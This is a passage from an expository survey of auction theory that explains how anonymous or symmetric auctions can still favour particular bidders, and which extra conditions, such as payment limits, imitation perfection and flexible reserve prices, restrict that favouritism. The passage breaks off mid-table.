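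The factors for one item therefore measure the cost of two simple formats, not of anonymity as such. The best anonymous truthful auction loses at most a factor of 2.62, since it cannot do worse than a posted price. But the examples in which a reserve price loses more than half the revenue do not show that every anonymous auction would. (Deb and Pai show that a seller who settles for a Bayes–Nash equilibrium can achieve still more with symmetric rules.)

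Tzamos and Wilkens work out the best anonymous truthful auction for digital goods, where the seller has a copy for every bidder. The seller sets each bidder's price in three steps.

1. Imagine that somebody has shuffled the bidders' names at random.
2. Use the other bids, together with the priors, to work out how likely this bidder is to have each possible value.
3. Offer her a copy at the price that earns the most given those probabilities.

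Ana and Ben have the same uniform priors as before, and the seller has a copy for each of them. If the other bid is above 40, it must have come from Ana, so the bidder being priced is Ben and the best price is 20. If the other bid is 40 or less, it came from Ben with probability 5/7, because his values are two and a half times as dense in that range as Ana's. The bidder being priced is then probably Ana, and the best price is 50.

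| Rule for selling copies to Ana and Ben | Average revenue |
| --- | --- |
| Personal prices of 50 and 20 | 35 |
| Best anonymous truthful auction | 31 |
| Best single price, about 29 | 28.6 |

Ana always faces a price of 50, because Ben never bids above 40. Ben faces his ideal price of 20 only when Ana's value is above 40, which happens 60% of the time. Otherwise the seller mistakes him for Ana, which lowers her average revenue by 4. The mechanism is still anonymous, because if the two bidders swapped bids, they would also swap outcomes.

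To see why no anonymous truthful auction does better, recall that shuffling the names does not change what an anonymous auction earns. The seller may therefore replace the separate priors, whose densities are f₁, …, f_n, with the joint density

g(x) = (1/n!) Σ_π f₁(x_π(1)) · … · f_n(x_π(n)),

which is the same for every bidder. Values are no longer independent under g, because a bid that looks like Ana's makes it likely that the other bidder is Ben. A truthful auction must offer each bidder a price that depends only on the other bids, and the seller earns the most by choosing the best price given what those bids imply. Since g treats all bidders alike, the resulting pricing formula is the same for everyone.

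This auction loses no revenue when all bidders share a prior, because there is nothing to infer, or when their possible values never overlap, because the other bids reveal who each bidder is. In Jin and Li's example, where buyer i always values a copy at 1/i, the best anonymous auction earns as much as personal prices, while a single price earns only 1.

### When the other bids reveal too little

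In less convenient cases, Tzamos and Wilkens find that the loss can be as large as with a single price, up to a constant factor. Without any restriction on the priors, it is of order n. The three buyers who value the painting at 100, 10,000 or 1,000,000 with very small probabilities show why. Two or more of them hardly ever want the painting at once, so even if the seller has a copy for each, a bidder who wants one almost always faces two bids of zero. The seller can't tell from those bids which buyer it is, so the seller can set only one price for that situation and earns about 1 instead of about 3.

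With regular priors, treating buyers alike loses at most a factor of order log n in revenue, because charging everyone a single price loses no more than that. Tzamos and Wilkens show that the loss can be this large even with uniform priors. In their example, there are g groups of bidders. The first has L bidders with values between 0 and 1, the second has 2L with values between 0 and 1/2, the third has 4L with values between 0 and 1/4, and so on. A seller who can tell the groups apart charges each group half its highest possible value and earns L/4 from it, or gL/4 in total.

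Without names, the seller sees a huge number of bids but cannot tell which group the missing bid came from. Small values are so common in the whole population that halving the price more than doubles the chance of a sale, until the price falls below the highest possible value in the last group. She therefore charges everybody less than that value and almost always earns at most 2L. Anonymity thus reduces her revenue by a factor of at least about g/8. Because the groups double in size, the number of groups, g, grows only with the logarithm of the number of bidders.

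The loss is smaller when the seller can confuse each bidder with only a few others. Tzamos and Wilkens rank the bidders by the lowest value each might have. They prove that if each bidder's range of possible values overlaps with those of at most k bidders ranked above her, the best anonymous auction loses at most a factor of order k, however many bidders there are. They also prove that no anonymous truthful auction can improve on this order.

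They achieve it with a *decreasing price mechanism*, which is simpler than the optimal auction. The seller announces one price for each rank, such as 80 for the highest bidder, 60 for the second and 30 for the third. She goes down the list of bids from the highest, sells a copy to each bidder who meets the price for that rank, and stops at the first who does not. If Ana bids 90, Ben 70 and Chloe 40, they pay 80, 60 and 30, for a total of 170. A single price would earn at most 140.

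Two details keep the mechanism truthful. First, if Ben bids 50 instead of 70, he misses the price of 60 and sales stop there, so Chloe gets nothing even though she bid more than 30. If sales continued, a bidder could get a lower price by dropping down the ranking. Second, if Ben bids 85, Ana could bid 70, come second and pay 60, so the seller charges her 60 automatically. Total revenue is then 150.

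When each bidder overlaps with at most one higher bidder, suitable prices guarantee at least a fifth of the revenue from Myerson's auction. Tzamos and Wilkens extend the mechanism to limited supplies and to advertising slots on a search results page, where the loss is again of order k.

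## Can an anonymous auction still favour particular bidders?

An anonymous auction treats equal bids equally, but bidders with equal values may not make equal bids, even in an ordinary first-price auction. Suppose again that Ana's value for the painting is uniform between 0 and 100 and Ben's is uniform between 0 and 40, and both know this. Ana can bid far below her value because Ben's is probably lower, while Ben has to bid closer to his. In equilibrium, Ana bids about 17 if she values the painting at 40, and Ben bids about 22 if he values it at 35, so Ben wins although Ana values it more. If they swap values, Ben wins again, with a bid of about 29 against Ana's 15.

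The seller in a first-price auction can't choose how much help Ben gets. Deb and Pai ask what she could achieve if she designed the payment rule. In their model, she sells one item to bidders whose private values are drawn independently from known priors, which may differ between bidders. Each bidder submits a single number, the highest number wins if it meets the reserve, and the same formula sets every bidder's payment. The formula may charge losers or pay bidders, and the seller may tailor it to the priors. Within these rules, she can favour particular bidders in almost any way she likes.

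### Why the same bid can cost two bidders different amounts

If Ana and Ben are the only bidders, each is always the other's rival, so an auction that bases each bidder's payment on the rival's bid can treat them differently without naming either.

The simplest example is a second-price auction in which the seller also pays a bonus of 10 to any bidder whose rival bids more than 40. A bidder's own bid doesn't affect her bonus, so bidding her value is still a dominant strategy. Ana never gets the bonus, because Ben never bids more than 40. Ben gets it whenever Ana's value is above 40, which happens 60% of the time, so it is worth 6 to him on average.

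The bonus changes how much Ben earns but not who wins. To change the winner too, the seller needs an equilibrium in which Ben outbids Ana even when her value is somewhat higher. Deb and Pai find one by working backwards from the outcome the seller wants. Suppose the seller wants to reproduce Myerson's auction, which gives the painting to the bidder with the highest virtual value.

1. Let each bidder's equilibrium bid be their virtual value, which is 2v − 100 for Ana and 2v − 40 for Ben. The highest bid wins if it is at least zero. These bids are scores, not offers of money.
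2. Work out what each bidder would pay on average in Myerson's auction. Ana bids 20 when her value is 60, and Myerson's auction would then charge her 38.75 on average. Ben bids 20 when his value is 30, and it would charge him 12.50.
3. Find one formula that produces both averages.

For a bid b between 0 and 40, the following formula works. The bidder

- pays 25 + 5b/8 + b²/320 if the rival bids at most 40;
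- receives 25 + 9b/8 + b²/320 if the rival bids more than 40.

These payments apply whether or not the bidder wins. A bidder pays nothing for a bid below zero and 55 for a bid above 40. If the rival also bids above 40, the payment is larger and rises with the bid.

| Bid | Ana's value | Ben's value | Payment if rival bids at most 40 | Payment if rival bids more | Ana's average payment | Ben's average payment |
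| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50 | 20 | 25 | −25 | 25 | 10 |
| 20 | 60 | 30 | 38.75 | −48.75 | 38.75 | 12.50 |
| 40 | 70 | 40 | 55 | −75 | 55 | 16 |

Ana always pays the amount in the fourth column, because Ben never bids above 40. Ana bids above 40 whenever her value is above 70, which happens 30% of the time. If Ben bids 20, he therefore pays 0.7 × 38.75 − 0.3 × 48.75 = 12.50 on average.

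Neither bidder wants to bid differently. If Ben's value is 30 and he bids 40 instead of 20, his chance of winning and his average payment are the same as if he had reported a value of 40 in Myerson's auction. That auction is truthful, so he cannot gain. The same argument applies to Ana. Ben also has no reason to bid above 40, since he would pay at least 55 for a painting worth at most 40 to him.

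The seller earns 30.7 on average, as much as in Myerson's auction and more than the 25 she could earn with an anonymous reserve price. If Ana values the painting at 60 and Ben values it at 35, Ana bids 20 and Ben bids 30, so Ben wins. The auction is still anonymous, because if they swapped bids, Ana would win and each would pay what the other would have paid.

### Bets on the rival's bid

The method works for other priors and other goals. Choose a cutoff c, and let G_A(c) and G_B(c) be the probabilities that Ana and Ben bid below it. For any given bid, let l be the payment if the rival bids below c and u the payment if the rival bids above it. If the seller wants this bid to cost Ana P_A on average and Ben P_B, she has to solve

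G_B(c) · l + (1 − G_B(c)) · u = P_A

G_A(c) · l + (1 − G_A(c)) · u = P_B.

These two equations have a solution whenever G_A(c) and G_B(c) differ. In the example, c is 40, so G_B(c) = 1 and G_A(c) = 0.7. A cutoff of zero would not work, because Ana and Ben each bid below zero half the time.

In Deb and Pai's example, values are uniformly distributed, between 2 and 4 for a strong bidder and between 1 and 2 for a weak one. With a cutoff of 1, a bidder who bids 1 pays 2.75 if the rival bids below 1 and receives 0.50 otherwise. The strong bidder faces a bid below 1 half the time, so it pays 1.125 on average. The weak bidder faces one only a quarter of the time, so it pays about 0.31 on average for the same bid.

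Deb and Pai compare these payments to the side bets that Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean studied in 1988. There, bidders' values are correlated, so each bidder can infer something about the others' values from her own. The seller offers bets on the others' values, and can design them so that a bidder does best by choosing the bet meant for her true value. Values in Deb and Pai's model are independent, but a bidder can still infer something about her rivals from her own identity. Ben knows that his rival is Ana, so he thinks his rival is fairly likely to bid above 40, while Ana knows that Ben never will. A bet that pays out when the rival bids above 40 is therefore valuable to Ben but worth nothing to Ana.

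### What the seller can achieve

Deb and Pai describe the possible outcomes using *hierarchical mechanisms*. Each bidder i has an index function I_i, which turns her value into a score that never falls as her value rises. The item goes to the bidder with the highest score if that score is at least zero, and ties are broken at random. The payments make truthful reporting a Bayes–Nash equilibrium and ensure that each bidder, averaging over the others' values, is willing to take part.

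Many familiar rules fit this description. Using the value itself as the index gives a second-price auction, and using the virtual value gives Myerson's auction. A seller can help a disadvantaged bidder by using the index v + s, which is a flat subsidy, or s · v with s above 1, which is a percentage subsidy.

By Theorem 1 in Deb and Pai's paper, a symmetric auction can produce only hierarchical mechanisms, except perhaps on a set of values with probability zero. This is because the highest bid must win, so the equilibrium bids serve as scores.

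By Theorem 2, a symmetric auction can produce a hierarchical mechanism exactly when the mechanism requires the same average payment from any two bidders who have the same score and whose scores have the same distribution. This condition holds automatically if no two bidders' scores have the same distribution. The construction with a cutoff covers two bidders, and a more complicated one covers any number.

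Myerson's auction always satisfies this condition. When priors are regular, this follows from the revenue curve R(q), which gives the seller's average revenue from offering a buyer the price they accept with probability q. A buyer's virtual value is the slope of this curve. If two buyers' virtual values have the same distribution, their curves have the same slope at every q, and since both curves start at zero, they are identical. The buyers therefore have the same prior, so Myerson's auction treats them alike. Deb and Pai prove that the condition also holds for irregular priors. Their result disproves Estelle Cantillon's 2008 conjecture that differences between bidders hurt the seller in any anonymous mechanism.

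Most subsidies are possible as well. Suppose the seller wants to give Ben a discount of 25, so his score is his value plus 25 and Ana's is her value. Ben's scores lie between 25 and 65 and Ana's between 0 and 100, so the distributions differ. Under one suitable formula, a bidder who bids 50 pays about 23.40 if the rival bids at most 65, and otherwise receives about 34.60. On average, Ana then pays about 23.40 for a bid of 50 and Ben about 3.10, the same as if the seller had announced the discount openly.

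This is a problem for laws that rely on anonymity to prevent discrimination. California and Michigan, for example, prohibit preferences by race, sex or ethnicity in government procurement. A symmetric auction formally complies because its rules don't mention any group, but an official with good data on past bids could use it to favour a particular group. Deb and Pai point out that a corrupt official could do this, as could one who wants to help disadvantaged firms.

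### The exception: levelling the field exactly

Suppose a weak bidder's value is uniform between 0 and 1 and a strong bidder's is uniform between 1 and 2. The seller wants to compensate for the difference exactly by adding 1 to the weak bidder's bid. Deb and Pai show that no symmetric auction can do this.

Both bidders' scores are now uniform between 1 and 2. A score of 1.5 gives either bidder a one-half chance of winning. The weak bidder has this score when his value is 0.5, and must pay 0.125 on average. The strong bidder has it when her value is 1.5, and must pay 0.625 on average. But both face the same distribution of rival scores, so any single formula charges them the same on average. The same problem arises with non-uniform values whenever the strong bidder's distribution is the weak bidder's shifted upwards and the subsidy equals the shift.

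Deb and Pai define the *statistical rank* of a value as the probability that the same bidder's value would have been lower. A symmetric auction can fail to produce a hierarchical mechanism only if two bidders' scores are the same function of their statistical ranks. This happens with Ana and Ben if the seller multiplies Ben's bids by 2.5, because both bidders' scores are then uniform between 0 and 100. With a score of 50, Ana would have to pay 12.50 on average and Ben 5.

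Ranking people within their own group is common outside auctions. Texas guarantees a place at its state university to pupils in the top tenth of their high-school class, a policy it adopted after outlawing explicit racial preferences in admissions. Allocating by rank need not cause a problem in an auction. When all bidders share a prior, a second-price auction gives the item to the bidder with the highest rank and charges bidders with equal scores the same price.

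Tossing a coin between several symmetric auctions removes some exceptions, but not the previous one. Suppose the seller wants to give each bidder a one-half chance of getting the item, charging the first nothing and the second 0.25 whether or not he wins. No single symmetric auction does this. But Deb and Pai note in their online appendix that she can toss a coin between two symmetric auctions, one that always gives the item to the first bidder free and one that always sells it to the second for 0.50.

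For the weak and strong bidders, randomising fails because the desired allocation is the only one that maximises the winner's average score. If we subtract 1 from both scores, they run from 0 to 1, and giving the item to the bidder with the higher score yields an average of 2/3. Any other allocation yields less, so a lottery over other allocations does too.

Nearly all choices of index functions, in a precise mathematical sense, avoid the exception, and Deb and Pai note that changing the subsidy slightly is enough. But index functions close to the exception require extreme payments. If the subsidy is 0.99, the two distributions of scores differ only by 1% of their weight at each end. A bid of 1.5 still has to cost the strong bidder about 0.5 more than the weak one on average, and this whole difference must come from those two small parts. Payments no larger than M can contribute at most 0.02M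 to it, so some payments must be at least about 25, for an item worth at most 2.

### What the bidders have to know

Even in the painting example, the payments are unlike those of any common auction. If Ben's value is 30 and he wins, he pays 38.75 and loses money. When Ana bids above 40, he loses the auction but receives 48.75, which brings his average payoff to 5.50. He is therefore willing to take part, but only if he can afford the occasional loss and trusts the seller to pay him.

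He also needs accurate beliefs about Ana. Suppose he still expects to win 60% of the time with a bid of 20, but thinks Ana has a 20% chance of bidding above 40 instead of 30%. He expects to pay 21.25 on average for a chance of winning worth 18 to him, so he prefers not to bid. In a second-price auction, this mistake would not matter, because bidding his value is best whatever Ana does. Deb and Pai acknowledge that bidders must know the priors in their auctions, but argue that bidders also need to know them to find their equilibrium bids in a first-price auction.

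Another difficulty is that Deb and Pai require the desired outcome to be an equilibrium of the auction, but not the only one. Suppose the seller wants Ben to get the painting free, however much each bidder values it. She can announce that nobody pays if one bid is 1 and the other is 0, and that both bidders pay a large fine otherwise. If Ben bids 1 and Ana bids 0, neither wants to change their bid. The same is true if Ana bids 1 and Ben bids 0. The rules favour whoever is expected to bid 1, so the seller still needs a way to ensure that this is Ben.

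These weaknesses suggest ways of limiting the seller. Deb and Pai show that she cannot always reproduce Myerson's auction if, for example, the law forbids payments by or to losers. *Imitation Perfection* (Mass, Fugger and colleagues, 2020) starts from Deb and Pai's result and proposes a different rule to restrict discrimination.

### When bidders can announce their names

Azrieli and Jain study the same question beyond auctions, including voting and the assignment of indivisible goods. They put no limit on what agents may report and find that symmetry is typically not very restrictive under Bayes–Nash equilibrium.

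If bidders can report anything, not just a bid, the seller can easily favour some of them. Under Deb and Pai's scheme, she would ask bidders for their names and punish those who give the same one. This would let her run any auction she likes, including Myerson's.

This scheme also has a second equilibrium, in which Ana claims to be Ben and Ben claims to be Ana. The seller can't detect the swap because their claims don't conflict. If either of them switches to the truth, both claim the same name, which the seller can detect, and the one who switched is punished.

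A court could easily recognise the purpose of such a scheme, and Deb and Pai argue that this makes their own result more relevant to policy. Their auctions don't use bidders' identities, so a regulator inspecting the rules would find only a formula for turning bids into payments.

Azrieli and colleagues show that an anonymous rule can give people unequal influence even without payments, and even if they report only their values. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe vote on a reform. It is worth either 10 or −100 to Ana, with equal probability, and likewise to Ben. To Chloe it is worth either 1 or −1. Each voter may report any of these four values. The reform passes if all three reports are positive, or if the reports, in any order, are

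- 10, 10 and −1;
- 1, 1 and −100; or
- −100, −100 and −100.

The last two combinations never occur when everyone is honest, but they remove the incentive to lie. Suppose Chloe opposes the reform. If she reports −1, it passes when Ana and Ben both report 10. She could prevent this by exaggerating to −100, but the reform would then pass when they both report −100. Each event has a probability of one quarter, so exaggerating gains her nothing. Similar calculations show that Ana and Ben can't gain by lying either.

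With honest reports, the reform passes exactly when Ana and Ben both want it, so each of them has a veto and Chloe's vote never makes a difference, even though swapping the three reports among the voters would never change the result. This inequality raises the voters' average total gain to 5, compared with 2.625 under the best anonymous rule that counts only votes for and against, which requires unanimity. Azrieli and colleagues prove that a similar improvement is possible if every voter has a small chance of having each of the four values, and for any larger number of voters. With only two voters, no anonymous rule can beat the better of two simple ones: passing the reform if at least one voter wants it, or only if both do.

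The rule depends heavily on the exact probabilities. If Ana and Ben each had a 60% chance of favouring the reform, there would be a 36% chance that both reported 10 and a 16% chance that both reported −100. Chloe would then report −100 whenever she opposed the reform. Azrieli and colleagues note that if voting honestly had to be a dominant strategy, the rule could not use the strength of preferences.

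### Truthful or anonymous, but not both

Azrieli and Jain find that under dominant strategies, symmetric mechanisms can produce only symmetric outcomes, meaning that people who exchange values also exchange outcomes. Suppose Ana has a dominant strategy in an anonymous game, which is to send the message m when her value is 70. Since m is best for her whatever the others send, it doesn't matter who they are or what she believes about them. Ben faces the same rules, so m is also best for him when his value is 70. If they exchange values, they therefore exchange messages, and because the rules are anonymous, they also exchange outcomes.

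This argument assumes that bidders with the same value make the same choice when they are indifferent. Suppose each of two bidders in a second-price auction can tick a box that makes the seller pay 5 to the other bidder. A bidder does equally well whether or not they tick it, whatever the other bidder does. If Ana always ticks the box and Ben never does, Ben always receives 5 and Ana never does.

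In a truthful auction for a single item, anonymity also prevents the seller from passing over the highest bidder, unless she uses a lottery. Each bidder faces a price that depends only on the others' bids. Suppose Ana and Ben are the only bidders, and each faced a price of 50 whenever the other bid 60. If both bid 60, both would want to buy, but there is only one painting. The price a bidder faces must therefore be at least as high as the other's bid, so only the highest bidder can win. *Optimal Discrimination-Free Auctions* shows that when outcomes must be free of discrimination, the most profitable auction is a second-price auction whose reserve price depends on the losing bids, which can earn more than any fixed reserve price. With Ana's and Ben's priors, the best reserve price is 50 whatever the losing bid is, so this auction earns 25.

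| Auction for one painting, Ana and Ben | Truthful | Anonymous | Average revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Myerson's auction | Yes | No | 30.7 |
| Deb and Pai's version of it | No | Yes | 30.7 |
| Best auction with both properties and no lottery | Yes | Yes | 25 |

Requiring only anonymity, or only dominant strategies, does not reduce this seller's revenue. Deb and Pai cite work by Manelli and Vincent and by Gershkov and colleagues, who proved that when values are private and independent, anything achievable in Bayes–Nash equilibrium is also achievable, on average, in dominant strategies. Their result allows the dominant-strategy mechanism to use bidders' names. If the seller has to ignore names, her revenue can depend on whether she requires dominant strategies or only Bayes–Nash equilibrium.

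This explains why Deb and Pai's result doesn't contradict the losses that Tzamos and Wilkens proved for anonymous auctions. Tzamos and Wilkens require auctions to be truthful, so the seller can use the other bids to guess who a bidder is, but cannot rely on what that bidder knows about rivals. In Deb and Pai's auctions, the seller does rely on that knowledge. Ben bids higher than Ana would at the same value because he knows who he is bidding against, so his bid reflects his identity.

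Deb and Pai's method also requires knowledge of the priors. The seller of digital goods who had no prior could not have used it, because she would not have known how to set the bets. Even a seller with excellent records of past bids needs the bidders to share her beliefs. A large firm that bids every week may know its rivals well enough, but a small firm bidding for the first time probably doesn't, and it may be the one the seller wants to help.

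## What must be added to anonymity to prevent discrimination?

An anonymity requirement applies to the formula that turns bids into outcomes. Favouritism can still enter when bidders choose their bids, so symmetric rules alone restrict the seller very little. Economists have proposed adding further limits on the payment formula, conditions on the equilibrium it produces, or conditions on who gets the item.

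### Simple limits on payments

Deb and Pai suggest restrictions that most familiar auctions satisfy in some form. They test these restrictions on their example of two bidders, in which the strong bidder's value is uniform between 2 and 4 and the weak bidder's is uniform between 1 and 2. In their symmetric version of Myerson's auction, each bidder bids their virtual value, which ranges from 0 to 4 for the strong bidder and from 0 to 2 for the weak one.

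Suppose first that losers may neither pay nor receive anything. A bid of 2 comes from either a strong bidder with a value of 3 or a weak one with a value of 2. When either wins with this bid, the rival's bid is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, so any anonymous formula charges both the same average price per win. But Myerson's auction charges the strong bidder an average of 2.50 per win and the weak one only 1.50, so the seller can no longer reproduce it with such a formula.

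This ban is easy to enforce, but it rarely stops the seller from discriminating. Deb and Pai prove that almost every mechanism they consider has a version in which losers are inactive. For example, the seller can still discriminate between Ana, whose value is uniform from 0 to 100, and Ben, whose value is uniform from 0 to 40. They bid their virtual values, which run from −100 to 100 for Ana and from −40 to 40 for Ben. A winner who bids 20 pays 51.67 if the rival bid at least −40, and receives 10 if the rival bid less. Only Ana bids below −40, so only Ben can receive the 10. Ana pays 0.75 × 51.67 = 38.75 on average for a bid of 20, and Ben pays 0.3 × 51.67 − 0.3 × 10 = 12.50, exactly as in Myerson's auction. Similar payments work for the other bids. Deb and Pai note that the seller would have less freedom if winners always had to pay a positive amount.

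In their online appendix, Deb and Pai consider *monotone* payments, where a bidder's payment never falls when the rival bids more. Under this restriction, a bidder who faces lower rival bids cannot pay more on average for the same bid. In their example, Myerson's auction charges the strong bidder 1.125 for a bid of 1 and the weak bidder about 0.31 for the same bid, even though the strong bidder faces the lower rival bids.

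Requiring instead that a bidder's payment never fall when her own bid rises limits how fast the strong bidder's average payment can grow relative to the weak bidder's. The strong bidder is at most twice as likely as the weak one to face any given rival bid, so her average payment can rise at most twice as fast. Myerson's auction requires it to rise 3.6 times as fast between bids of 0 and 1.

Requiring payments to be continuous in both bids has much less effect. The seller can replace a jump at a cutoff with a steep slope and adjust the payments to keep the same averages. Continuity rules out Myerson's auction only for some irregular priors, under which a range of one bidder's values has the same score and the other bidder can have that score too. The other bidder would then bid slightly more to win much more often for almost the same payment.

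Taken literally, continuity would also rule out first-price and second-price auctions, because a bidder's payment jumps when she starts to win. Monotonicity in the rival's bid would rule them out too, since a winner's payment drops to zero once the rival outbids her. A regulator who wants to keep these auctions has to apply the restrictions to winners and losers separately.

The last restriction is that no winner may pay more than the item is worth to her and no loser may pay anything. In Deb and Pai's example, a strong bidder with a value of 3 bids 2, always wins and must pay 2.50 on average, so the formula must charge her at least 2.50 against some rival bid between 0 and 2. But a weak bidder with a value of 2 also bids 2 and sometimes faces that rival bid, so she would pay at least 2.50 for an item worth 2 to her.

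A regulator cannot check this restriction by reading the formula, because values are private and bids need not be offers of money. The seller could also evade it by charging a large enough entry fee and then only giving rebates in the auction itself. To prevent this, the regulator would have to count the fee as part of the payment.

None of these limits determines which equilibrium bidders play. Mass and colleagues point out that the limits permit the second-price auction, including its equilibrium in which a favourite bids very high, everyone else bids zero and the favourite pays nothing.

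### Imitation perfection

Mass and colleagues propose a further condition on symmetric auctions, which they call *imitation perfection*. After the auction, every bidder must be able to say of any other bidder: "I could have had almost exactly that outcome." To imitate someone who bid more, she would have bid slightly above that person, and to imitate someone who bid less, slightly below. (The definition makes an exception for bidders who tie for the highest bid.)

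Suppose Ana bids 90, Ben 70 and Chloe 40. In a first-price auction, Ana pays 90, and Ben could have won at almost the same price by bidding just over 90. In a second-price auction, Ana pays 70. Ben would still have had to bid more than 90 to win, and he would then have paid 90, the highest losing bid. He could not have won at Ana's price, so the second-price auction fails the test.

The same reasoning applies to any auction in which a winner's payment rises with the losing bids, since whoever overtakes the winner turns her bid into a losing bid. Mass and colleagues prove that an auction is imitation-perfect exactly when two conditions hold:

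- a bidder's payment depends only on her own bid and on whether she wins;
- the payments for winning and for losing each change continuously with the bid.

First-price and all-pay auctions meet both conditions. Deb and Pai's bets on the rival's bid break the first.

Imitation perfection rules out the most extreme favouritism, in which a favourite gets the item free because the rules impose a fine if anyone else bids. Under this condition, any rival who wanted the item could outbid the favourite and pay almost nothing, so the favourite's free win would no longer be an equilibrium.

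Mass and colleagues also prove, more generally, that in every equilibrium of an imitation-perfect auction, two bidders with the same prior and the same value have the same average payoff, however different the other bidders are.

The main idea of the proof is that such bidders must use the same strategy. Suppose Ben and Chloe have the same prior, but Chloe bids more than Ben would over some range of values.

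1. At the top of the range, Ben could match Chloe's average payoff by bidding just above her, so his payoff there is at least as high as hers.
2. At the bottom, Chloe could match Ben's payoff in the same way, so hers is at least as high as his.
3. Ben's payoff must therefore grow at least as much as Chloe's between the bottom and the top.
4. But a bidder's average payoff grows with her value at a rate equal to her chance of winning. Chloe bids more and wins more often, so her payoff grows faster, which is a contradiction.

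The guarantee is weaker for bidders with different priors. Mass and colleagues bound the difference between two bidders' payoffs when they have the same value, and the bound depends on how far apart their priors are. Bidders with nearly identical priors are therefore almost fully protected, but Ana and Ben are not. In a first-price auction, Ana's average payoff is about 17 when her value is 40, while Ben's is about 11 at the same value because he faces a stronger rival.

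An official can also still choose which imitation-perfect auction to run. In an example from Mass and colleagues, the weaker bidder's value is uniform between 0 and 5, and the stronger bidder's is uniform between 0 and 10. The weaker bidder does at least as well in a first-price auction as in an all-pay auction at every value, and 39% better at a value of 2.9. The stronger bidder prefers the all-pay auction, where its payoff is 24% higher at a value of 3.4. These advantages are real, but far smaller than that of getting an item for free.

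### What imitation perfection costs

When all bidders share a prior, an auction can satisfy imitation perfection and still be efficient or, if the prior is regular, maximize revenue. A first-price auction without a reserve price gives the item to the bidder who values it most, and one with the right reserve price earns as much as Myerson's auction when the prior is regular.

When priors differ, Mass and colleagues show that, apart from special cases, no imitation-perfect auction can achieve either goal. The item always goes to the bidder with the highest value only if bidders with equal values bid the same amount. But the winner's payment depends only on her own bid, so each bidder wants to bid just enough to beat the rivals she expects, and Ana expects weaker rivals than Ben does. The same argument, applied to virtual values, rules out Myerson's auction.

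These results assume that the auction never pays bidders and that nobody can reduce her payment by bidding more. Without these assumptions, an auction can discriminate even if payments depend only on the bid and whether it wins. For example, suppose anyone who bids 20 pays 82.50 if she wins and receives 92.50 if she loses. Ana wins with this bid 75% of the time and Ben 60% of the time, so on average Ana pays 38.75 and Ben pays 12.50, the same amounts as in Myerson's auction. A regulator should therefore ban subsidies as well as payments that depend on rivals' bids.

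Another drawback of banning second-price auctions is losing a format in which bidders do not have to guess what their rivals will do. The ban also seems broader than necessary, because with three or more bidders any positive reserve price removes the equilibrium in which all but one bidder bid zero.

The strongest argument for imitation perfection is that it is easy to check. An inspector needs only the payment rule and does not have to know the bidders' beliefs or calculate the equilibrium. Mass and colleagues note that more than 250,000 public authorities buy goods and services in the European Union, so nobody could analyse every auction they design.

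### Reserve prices that depend on losing bids

*Optimal Discrimination-Free Auctions* instead requires that bidders who exchange values also exchange outcomes. The optimal auction under this requirement is a second-price auction with what the paper calls a *flexible reserve price*, one that depends on the losing bids.

The paper also characterises the whole family of these auctions by axioms. Without a lottery, a truthful, anonymous auction for one item cannot set a bidder's price below the highest rival bid, so the seller can choose only how far above that bid to set it.

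With Ana's and Ben's usual priors, this freedom doesn't help, because the best reserve price is always 50. But suppose Ben's value is instead uniform between 20 and 40, while Ana's is still uniform between 0 and 100. A losing bid below 20 must be Ana's, so the winner is Ben and the best reserve price is 20. A losing bid between 20 and 40 is Ben's with probability at least 80%, so the winner is probably Ana and the best reserve price is 50.

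| Auction | Average revenue |
| --- | --- |
| Second-price, best fixed reserve price (25) | 27.4 |
| Second-price, reserve of 20 or 50 depending on the losing bid | 29.0 |
| Myerson's auction, which uses names | 36.3 |

The flexible reserve raises revenue by about 6%, but the seller keeps the painting whenever Ana's value is between 20 and 50, which happens 30% of the time. The flexible reserve also makes collusion more tempting. If Ana's value is 45 and Ben's is 30, Ana faces a price of 50 and does not buy. If Ben agreed to bid 10, she would pay 20 and gain 25, which she could share with him. With a fixed reserve of 25, the same agreement would save her only 5.

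The inspector's task is simple here because the seller can publish the reserve formula in advance and anyone can check it against the bids. Bidders do not need to know the priors, though the seller does. But the formula can still help a favourite. If the seller drops the reserve price whenever the losing bid is below 20, only Ben benefits, since he is the only bidder whose rival ever bids so little. His average price when he wins falls from 20 to 10. Swapping the bidders' values would still swap their outcomes, so the auction would remain discrimination-free by the paper's definition. Knyazev (2018) shows in *Four Essays in Auction Theory and Contest Theory* how a designer can favour one bidder by choosing a particular symmetric auction.

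### A seller who has favourites

Arozamena and colleagues ask what a biased seller would do under a similar requirement, that bidders who swap values must also swap their chances of winning and their payments. In their model, all bidders share a regular prior. The seller maximizes her revenue plus a weighted sum of the bidders' payoffs, with weights between 0 and 1 that are higher for her favourites.

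Without that requirement, she would lower the reserve price for her favourites and let them beat rivals with higher values. Under it, she cannot make a rule for the highest bidder without applying it to everyone, and each bidder is equally likely to have the highest value. Only the average weight, a, therefore affects her choice. She gives the item to the bidder with the highest value if it is at least r, where

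r = (1 − a) · (1 − F(r))/f(r).

If values are uniform between 0 and 100, this gives r = 100(1 − a)/(2 − a). Suppose all three bidders have this prior and the seller values a favourite's payoff as much as her own revenue.

| Favourites among three bidders | Reserve price |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 50 |
| 1 | 40 |
| 2 | 25 |
| 3 | 0 |

The seller can help a favourite only by lowering the price for everybody. Adding a bidder who is not a favourite lowers the average weight and raises the reserve price. A seller who cared only about revenue, by contrast, would set the same reserve price regardless of the number of bidders.

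Banning discrimination can greatly increase revenue. Suppose Ana and Ben are the only bidders, both have values uniform between 0 and 100, and the seller gives full weight to Ben's payoff and none to Ana's. If the seller may discriminate, the best auction earns 25 on average and leaves Ben with 33.3. If not, the seller sets a reserve of 33.3 for both, earns 39.5 and leaves Ben with 12.3. A seller who gave no weight to either bidder's payoff would earn 41.7.

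Arozamena and colleagues identify three ways the ban affects revenue. It raises revenue by stopping a favourite from beating a rival with a higher value and by stopping favourites from buying at very low values. But it also lowers the reserve price for everyone else, which reduces revenue. This last effect disappears if the seller gives full weight to at least one favourite, because she would then always sell the item even without the ban. In that case, the ban never lowers revenue, whatever the number of bidders, and raises it unless all the weights are equal. For two bidders with smaller weights, they prove the same result under conditions on the prior that uniform distributions satisfy. They found no example in which the ban reduces revenue.

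The argument assumes a fixed number of bidders. Arozamena and colleagues cite an earlier result that when bidders decide whether to enter, even a seller with favourites does best with a non-discriminatory auction, so the ban changes nothing. They leave the case of different priors open.

### Rules, equilibria and outcomes

These proposals apply at different stages of the auction.

| Addition to anonymity | What it restricts | What it guarantees |
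| --- | --- | --- |
| Deb and Pai's limits on payments | Mostly the rule | Nothing about the choice of equilibrium |
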